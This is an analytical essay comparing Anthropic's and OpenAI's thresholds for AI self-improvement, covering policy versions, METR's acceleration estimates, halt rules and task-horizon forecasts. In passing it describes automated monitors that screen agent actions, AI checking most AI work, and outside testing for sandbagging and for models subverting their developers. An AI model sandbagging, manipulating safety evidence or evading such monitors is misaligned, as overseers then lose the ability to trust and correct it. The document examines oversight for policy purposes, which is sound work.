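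In one experiment, Anthropic tried to test some of that judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news, a secondary source. Choosing one step is very different from choosing a project, where the researcher may not learn for months that the choice was wrong.

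Staff surveys at least cover the whole job. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, according to the same site. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express's report on METR's investigation. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

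These numbers are weak evidence about a threshold. Respondents have to imagine how much they would have done without AI. Some of their current output is work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a tidier tool, and it counts even if it is worth little. METR's figures also came partly from informal polls on the company's Slack, where enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. Even an accurate twelvefold gain in output would not mean twelvefold progress. METR found that the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before.

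### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the threshold from whether AI could do a researcher's job to how fast research progresses. Anthropic reasoned that fast progress in fields such as weapons development, energy, robotics or AI itself could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. It chose to test only for AI research at first, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could make all the other threats arrive quickly.

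Effective compute grows multiplicatively, so fitting two years' progress into one squares the usual yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If effective compute normally grew 35-fold a year, doubling the rate would mean 1,225-fold growth (35²), or roughly a thousandfold.

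If AI speeds up only the algorithms, it has to more than double the pace of algorithmic progress to meet the threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power would still grow threefold, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for an 81-fold total increase. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), or a progress multiplier of 3 in *AI 2027*'s terms.

Readers of version 3.0 noticed that its threshold could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the pace of progress, which is the stricter reading because doubling research labour doesn't necessarily double progress.

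Version 3.1 also created two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The baseline for that rate changed from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new baseline is harder to debate because it is an estimate of a hypothetical pace rather than a historical record.

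In July, version 3.4 added a second baseline. The rate must now also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI has kept it steady, that would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic added the baseline because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and such a steady trend might well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up.

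That reason is fair if the only worry is an accelerating loop. But in this example AI would produce half of all progress, and people would already struggle to check so much of its work, even with the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic relies on its separate sabotage threshold to address this problem. The July change also made the acceleration threshold harder to meet when models may have been close to it. The change took effect a week before the date by which METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

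Anthropic doesn't derive the factor of two from anything, and OpenAI chose five for its own test. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. It has not added any for AI research, although automating a junior researcher's job was once such a threshold.

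### A quarter of the work at less than double the pace

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Five days before the release, Anthropic had reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale designed by Epoch. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4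 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in the lowest tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

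Anthropic's models were therefore judging the contribution of Anthropic's models, and they could overstate or understate it. A written record may show that Claude produced the code but omit the time a researcher spent deciding what code was worth writing, which would make Claude's share look too large. It may also omit help that someone got from Claude before posting a result, which would make the share look too small. If the grader's errors are roughly constant, the rise from 1% to 26% is more reliable than the 26% figure. Having people independently rate a random sample of the tasks would show how far the grader can be trusted.

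Even if the index is exactly right, it doesn't conflict with the system card. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same people could do 1.35 times as much, by the formula 1/(1 − f) in Kwa's model. This leaves out the help Claude gives with other tasks. If Claude also doubled the speed of the roughly 64% of the work in which it collaborates, and did nothing for the remaining 10%, people could do about 2.4 times as much.

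That would still be a gain in research labour rather than in progress. Anthropic has already found that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments also have to wait for chips, and an AI can finish many tasks that don't matter much. Any effect on scores is also delayed, because work Claude led in August affects models the company finishes later.

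An index of 26% is therefore compatible with a speed-up of less than two. That is not very reassuring, because the same formula gives a factor of 2 when AI does half the work and 10 when it does nine tenths. If the index keeps climbing as it did between February and August, its effect on research labour will grow much faster than the index itself.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

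Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration had been close to a factor of two since the summer. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) put the figure at "less than a factor of 2" (reported in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

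METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted version. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

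A difference of 0.03 is too small to matter here because METR's estimate of 1.9 times is far too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the company was on.

METR's wider investigation strengthened the case for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI. With a speed-up of 1.9 times, AI would account for an increase of about 70% over the old pace. The threshold requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it, so the case was close on this condition too. Cotra compared her METR colleagues' findings with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed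 the threshold.

Anthropic's position changed across versions of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. At that point, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In another amendment on 10 November, the company said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

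A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the system card is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

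Deciding on expectations is useful because benchmark scores are lagging indicators. By the time they show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that doubled it. Without the words "or expect", Anthropic could have waited for certainty and missed the point at which precautions would help most.

However, outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic had METR redact, among other things, its forecasts of how future models would score, to avoid helping other developers. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects from them. The lack of evidence matters less than usual for safety here, because Anthropic's decision was inconvenient for the company itself. It would matter a great deal if Anthropic later decided, based on forecasts nobody else could see, that it was no longer over the threshold.

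### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic's first policy required it to stop if it reached a threshold without the right safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, adds that the company could always revise its commitments and that people had too readily read them as unbreakable. The later versions leave Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

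For a company over the AI research threshold, version 3.4 has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on security, aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from its own staff and models
- systematically assess Claude's alignment, partly by studying the model's internal workings
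- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

The other column, which is far more demanding, lists what every developer should be able to show at this level. A developer should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models don't have dangerous goals, while treating its own evidence with suspicion, because AI may by then have produced much of it and may be able to manipulate it. Anthropic writes of these standards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

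Anthropic had begun parts of its plan before the determination. It had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the bug bounty goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic also monitored its AI agents extensively. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people looked at about 50 of them, so AI did nearly all of the checking of AI work.

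The policy still contains two promises to delay, both dependent on what competitors do. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. With OpenAI reporting similar progress, Anthropic could easily conclude that it has no such lead.

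The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, as far as it can judge them, and delay development and deployment as needed to do so. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make such an argument.

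Several duties in Anthropic's policy, including full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, the company concluded that its rate of progress met the threshold, but it still doubted that its newest released model did. It says it is still evaluating the implications. Until it names a model, it is unclear whether those duties have begun. According to UA.News, Anthropic is considering another revision of the policy, meant to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models.

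## OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement

OpenAI still has a rule of the kind that Anthropic dropped. If one of its models reaches the top level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, the company is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the level is much higher than Anthropic's, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it.

The framework's first version, a beta from December 2023, assessed self-improvement as part of "model autonomy", which covered both doing AI research and surviving outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in this category. A model would rate high if it could carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that were a significant step towards improving itself. It would rate critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, copy itself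 out of OpenAI's systems, or support and replicate itself with little human direction.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three "tracked categories", alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests its models in these categories and prepares safeguards for them. OpenAI moved self-replication and long unsupervised action to a list for further research because it thought its account of those threats was not yet mature. It also dropped the low and medium levels, which had not affected its decisions.

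OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because of the risk of "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", with harms that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. A hard-to-track risk is difficult to reconcile with one of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a category, which is that it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm.

| Level | What the model must do | OpenAI's reason | Response |
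|---|---|---|---|
| High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so the safety and security investments needed for Critical should be well advanced | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical | Be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or cause a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | New capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for current oversight, including risks to human control of the AI itself | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

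### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI gives no speed-up factor for its High threshold. If an assistant is worth about as much as the researcher it helps, reaching High would double the amount of research labour. The pace of progress would less than double, because experiments would still have to wait for chips, so a company would probably reach High before Anthropic's twofold threshold.

The fixed 2024 baseline keeps the level from rising as people get used to better tools. But the baseline gets harder to apply each year, since researchers who joined later have no 2024 work at OpenAI to compare against.

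In a survey in the November 2026 edition of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents raise each person's output by two thirds, which is less than an extra colleague for each person would add. This estimate is crude because the trade was hypothetical and because a team that had to lose four people would try to lose those it needed least.

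OpenAI requires only security controls when a model reaches High in AI self-improvement, although its reason for the requirement is that its investments in safety research, operations and security should all be well advanced by then. For a model at High in cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment seems at least as relevant to a model that helps every researcher build the next model. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response if such a model can also carry out long plans without human direction.

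### What a halt would mean

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is a superhuman research scientist agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it could identify such an agent before the agent had changed the pace of progress. The second is a fivefold speed-up in progress, a lagging indicator because it can be seen only after the pace has changed.

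Meeting either test would trigger the halt, which has no fixed length. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on version 2, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI would write the missing standard itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, would then judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The company's leadership would make the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

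OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity carries the same instruction to halt, but OpenAI only partly paused its work when a model might have reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it set stricter security requirements and paused many workloads that didn't meet them, but continued some Astra training and evaluation. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

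The pause also shifted work to other models. In the week after the August finding, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the research workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed.

Pausing work on only the Critical model may be acceptable for cybersecurity, because the danger comes from the particular model that can break into systems. But pausing work on a model that speeds up AI research would do little if the company kept using it to build other models. The framework doesn't make clear whether "further development" means work on the Critical model or all the research that the model accelerates, and only pausing all of that research would slow the feedback loop.

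### The rewrite of the framework

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It appears not to have done so for cybersecurity, since it judged Astra under the 2025 version.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. The press called this a rewrite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023.

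OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says OpenAI is working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. Neither document seems to set a new level for self-improvement, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by the start of December. The levels in that framework therefore still stand, though OpenAI has announced that it will change the framework around them.

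One possible direction for new levels comes from a proposal made about 1 December by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. They want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely options.

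A measure like this could make the lagging indicator more precise, because researchers could compare how long a given fall in perplexity took in 2024 with how long it takes now. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which are both reasoning models, so perplexity could miss much of that improvement. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

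### The case that Critical comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that no outside body checks it.

The author dismisses the leading indicator because it applies only once a model does AI research better than the best people, which leaves no time to act. The lagging indicator requires progress at five times the old pace for "several months". The author assumes six months at exactly that pace and calculates that roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the halt.

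Six months at five times the normal pace is 2.5 years of progress, not three. Three would be right if the pace had risen steadily from normal to fivefold over the previous two months, which would add another half-year of progress. If "several" means three months, the total at full speed is only 15 months. The objection holds whether the total is 2.5 years or 15 months. On METR's long-run trend, with a doubling time of 207 days, 2.5 years of progress would raise a 50% horizon of 16 hours to about two work-months. Research that is already five times faster may well keep getting faster during the wait.

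OpenAI has some room to act earlier. It calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that have reached Critical or that it forecasts will, and it promises to begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A company that took these commitments seriously wouldn't wait six months to see whether the faster pace lasted. But the instruction to halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and the framework sets no minimum confidence for a forecast.

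OpenAI's own example confirms the complaint about measurement. The company suggests that a generational improvement might speed up "to just 4 weeks", which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. That fits the release dates of o1 in December 2024 and o3 the following April, about 19 weeks apart. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later, and the time from the preview of o1 to the release of o3 was 31 weeks. One fifth of the time between the same two models is therefore between three and six weeks, depending on which dates are used. Applying the threshold would also require deciding whether a later pair of models represents an equal improvement.

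The author suggests that OpenAI could commit to a fivefold increase in the rate at which METR's 50% horizon doubles as its threshold, if that is what it means. This would be much clearer, but OpenAI would still have to choose a baseline. Five times the long-run pace is a doubling every 41 days, while five times the pace METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2024 is a doubling every 18 days.

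The author goes too far in suggesting that a fivefold acceleration might be within the error of measurement. The evidence is Epoch's estimate of how fast pre-training algorithms become more efficient, whose 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about three, not five, and some of the error would cancel out because it would affect measurements before and after the speed-up equally. Inside access can also allow a more precise estimate, such as METR's for Anthropic, which is 1.9 times with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An estimate of five with the same relative precision would have an interval of about four to seven. That would leave little doubt that something drastic had happened, whereas METR's interval for Anthropic extends both below and above two. It is at least easier to recognise when a high threshold has been crossed, but OpenAI has to say what it is measuring.

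### Who checks, and who else is racing

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to some of its internal models, code and training data. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards", and objects that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. These assessments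 could reveal whether a model is trying to subvert its developers, but they aren't designed to establish whether research is going five times as fast, which METR could at least estimate for Anthropic.

The author also calls one clause of the framework an escape hatch. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

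The clause makes some sense for biological weapons. If one company has released a model that helps anyone make a pathogen, restrictions on a similar model do less good, since an attacker can use the unprotected one. The reasoning is much weaker for self-improvement. Two companies that each risk losing control of a self-improving system create two chances of disaster, and the second adds to the danger even if the first is worse. If OpenAI strictly applied its condition about overall risk, it could hardly ever use the clause at this level. The concern is that OpenAI itself would judge whether it met that condition while a competitor was pulling ahead.

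### A red line at two months

As an alternative, the LessWrong post proposes a halt when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The threshold is based on the post's estimate that a good human researcher, working without AI, needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The post calls two months "somewhat arbitrary" and says it might even be too permissive, but that making a concrete commitment in advance matters more than the number.

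A paper is a better choice of threshold than most tasks because writing one takes a researcher through the whole research cycle, from the idea through the experiments to a result that has to satisfy other experts. An AI that could do this reliably would be doing much of what a research scientist does.

METR's horizon is a poor measure of whether an AI can write a paper. The researcher who needs two months to write one knows the field, whereas METR times people who lack that background. Kwa and colleagues also estimate that writing a good paper is much messier than their test tasks. An AI could have a horizon above two months on METR's tasks and still write papers that NeurIPS would reject. It could also get a paper accepted before its horizon reached two months, because a horizon is an average over many tasks and the AI may be unusually good at writing papers.

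The proposal also gives no argument that danger begins at two months. That is twice METR's one-month level, and AI may reach either level only after the feedback loop in AI research has started.

The author hoped for about two years to prepare, assuming the task horizon doubles roughly every three and a half months. That estimate seems to measure the two-month red line in calendar time. Two calendar months contain 1,460 hours, which is 6.5 doublings from a 16-hour horizon and would take 23 months. Two work-months contain only 334 hours, which is 4.4 doublings and would take 15 months. In that case, the red line would fall in mid-2027, counting from METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anyone adopting the proposal would need to write it in working hours, since the choice changes the date by about eight months.

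The post drew few comments, and none defended OpenAI's level or disputed the two-month figure. One commenter argued for stopping immediately because each new model makes a later pause harder and nobody should trust companies or countries to stop when the time comes. The author agreed that a pause now would be ideal but thought a future line would be more politically acceptable. Political acceptability is a fair reason to choose a later line, but it doesn't show where the danger starts.

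### Comparing the speed-up factors

The post contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. Both factors refer to overall progress, including gains from more computing power. The progress multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms, so they need converting before they can be compared with these factors.

If algorithms supply half of progress and computing power keeps growing as before, a multiplier of m on algorithmic progress makes overall progress (m + 1)/2 times as fast. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of F therefore requires a multiplier of 2F − 1.

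| Level | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 3 | 2 |
| Superhuman coder, Jurkovic | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's lagging indicator | 9 | 5 |
| AI also superhuman at choosing experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland | 25 | 13 |

On these central estimates, a superhuman coder would take a company well past Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI could therefore have AI doing all its coding, very quickly, and still not be obliged to halt.

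The gap between Lifland's figure and OpenAI's is too small to rely on. If algorithms supplied 55% of progress instead of half, Lifland's multiplier would give an overall factor of 5.1. His 80% interval for the multiplier, 2.5 to 40, corresponds to overall factors from less than 2 to more than 20. The gap between Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five is more reliable, since both companies state their factors directly. It is wider when measured by progress in algorithms alone, which would have to be nine times as fast to reach OpenAI's factor and three times as fast to reach Anthropic's.

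OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with the 2024 pace, whatever has changed since. If its progress had already doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, a further speed-up of 2.5 times would reach five times the 2024 pace. Under Anthropic's test, progress would still have to double again, because one of its baselines is the pace expected without significant help from AI. OpenAI does require the model to be "causing" the faster improvement, but it doesn't specify how much of the speed-up must come from the model.

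*AI 2027* also casts doubt on OpenAI's "leading" and "lagging" labels. In its simulation, the median time between a superhuman coder and an AI that is also superhuman at choosing experiments is about four months. The later system is close to OpenAI's superhuman research scientist. Overall progress would pass five times the old pace during those four months, and the research scientist could arrive before that pace had lasted "several months". The leading indicator would then apply first, but by then progress might already be 13 times the old pace. If takeoff were this quick, neither indicator would give much warning. The lagging indicator would be more useful in a slower takeoff, because OpenAI would have more time between the fivefold pace and anything faster.

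OpenAI sets a higher factor than Anthropic, but it is also supposed to stop when it passes its threshold, while Anthropic can continue. A company has good reason to want stronger evidence before halting than before publishing another report. That might justify a factor above two, but OpenAI gives no argument for choosing five.

### The research intern

OpenAI describes its research goals in terms of human jobs, and for one goal it also gives a task length. In October 2025, Altman set the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*).

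On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need.

OpenAI published no single test with a pass mark. For its most relevant evidence, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents' attempts at tasks from researchers succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

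OpenAI quotes no success rate for tasks of several days. By October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and these take at most one working day. On METR's curve, with β at 0.86 as before, that implies a success rate of about 14% on a three-day task. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because an intern may have a supervisor, and agents would succeed more often with one. But "a few days" describes some of the tasks the system can do with help, and shouldn't be read as a 50% horizon.

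The classifier's results may be too high or too low. OpenAI left out attempts whose outcome was uncertain, and those may include more failures than successes. Researchers have also been giving the agents harder work as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate without any decline in ability. Results depend heavily on the type of work. In the November update, OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run and serve models.

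The rest of the September evidence shows how much researchers used the agents:

- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, up from modest amounts at the start of the year. By October this had reached $2,400.
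- The number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly.
- Staff were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support.

None of this directly tests whether a system can do a research intern's job. An agent can run for three days and produce nothing useful, and a researcher may start more experiments because they have become easier to run. Still, people probably wouldn't keep using more agents if they found them useless. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well placed to judge, but he works for the company that makes the model. Human interns are also there to learn to become researchers.

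OpenAI defines the automated researcher more vaguely, as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, making repeated improvements possible. The definition doesn't include a task length. If the length of task an AI could do with a given amount of help doubled every four months, it would grow from three days in September 2026 to about three work-months by March 2028, which is long enough for many research projects. But an automated researcher would also have to choose what to work on, and in the September data high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

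Meeting its goal for 2028 could bring OpenAI close to its Critical level. A supervised researcher needn't be superhuman, so OpenAI could build one without meeting the leading indicator. But the company would be running many copies of a system designed to improve its successors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully autonomous RSI safely. If its automated researcher were better than the best human scientists, version 2 would require a halt until the company had specified the missing safeguards.

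## How the levels compare, and whether a crossing could be observed

Six of the proposed levels have a length in working hours. The table shows how far each is from Claude Mythos Preview, which had the longest horizon METR had published by spring 2026. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. The dates assume that horizons double every four months, counting from March 2026.

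| Level | Task length | Success rate | Doublings away | Date at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's one month | 167 hours | 50% | 3.4 | spring 2027 |
| The LessWrong post's two months | 334 hours | 50% | 4.4 | late summer 2027 |
| *AI 2027*'s first milestone after RE-Bench | about 90 hours | 80% | 4.9 | autumn 2027 |
| Superhuman coder, Jurkovic | 240 hours | 80% | 6.3 | spring 2028 |
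| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | 2,000 hours | 80% | 9.3 | spring 2029 |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland | 20,000 hours | 80% | 12.7 | mid-2030 |

The distances to the 50% levels may be overstated, because they are measured from 16 hours, which is a lower bound. The 80% success rate listed for Kokotajlo's requirement is an inference. Kokotajlo forecasts an earlier date than the table gives because he expects growth to accelerate.

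### Why the 50% and 80% levels don't form one list

The rows run from nearest to furthest, but an AI won't necessarily reach the levels in that order. Comparing them requires assuming a ratio between an AI's 50% horizon and its 80% horizon, which was about 5.2 for Claude Mythos Preview. If later models keep that ratio, *AI 2027*'s first milestone, 90 hours at 80% success, is equivalent to about 460 hours at 50%, so an AI would pass the two-month level first. If later models are more consistent and the ratio falls below 3.7, an AI would reach the *AI 2027* milestone first.

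The ratio may already be that low. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR says that uncertainty about how long tasks take people probably makes 80% horizons look too short. It also makes 50% horizons look too long for the most capable models. One correction would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. METR stresses that both figures are very uncertain and that the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the central corrections give a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.7 hours, a ratio of three. The one-month level is then 3.9 doublings away, *AI 2027*'s milestone 4.6 and the two-month level 4.9.

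Counting in doublings also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian found this roughly true above half an hour, but METR has so few tasks longer than 16 hours that nobody can check it for horizons near a month. He recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how well the curve fits, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

All six levels also refer to software work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. If that gap persisted, an AI with a one-month horizon in software would have a horizon of about two to four hours in screen work.

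### Levels with no length in hours

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what horizon would correspond to its thresholds for AI research, so the table omits those thresholds. An outsider could try to estimate the horizons, but Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates for a single job differ by a factor of 83, even though they used the same definition and task suite. Anthropic's test of replacing its whole research staff covers a broader job than the one they considered, because it includes deciding what to research.

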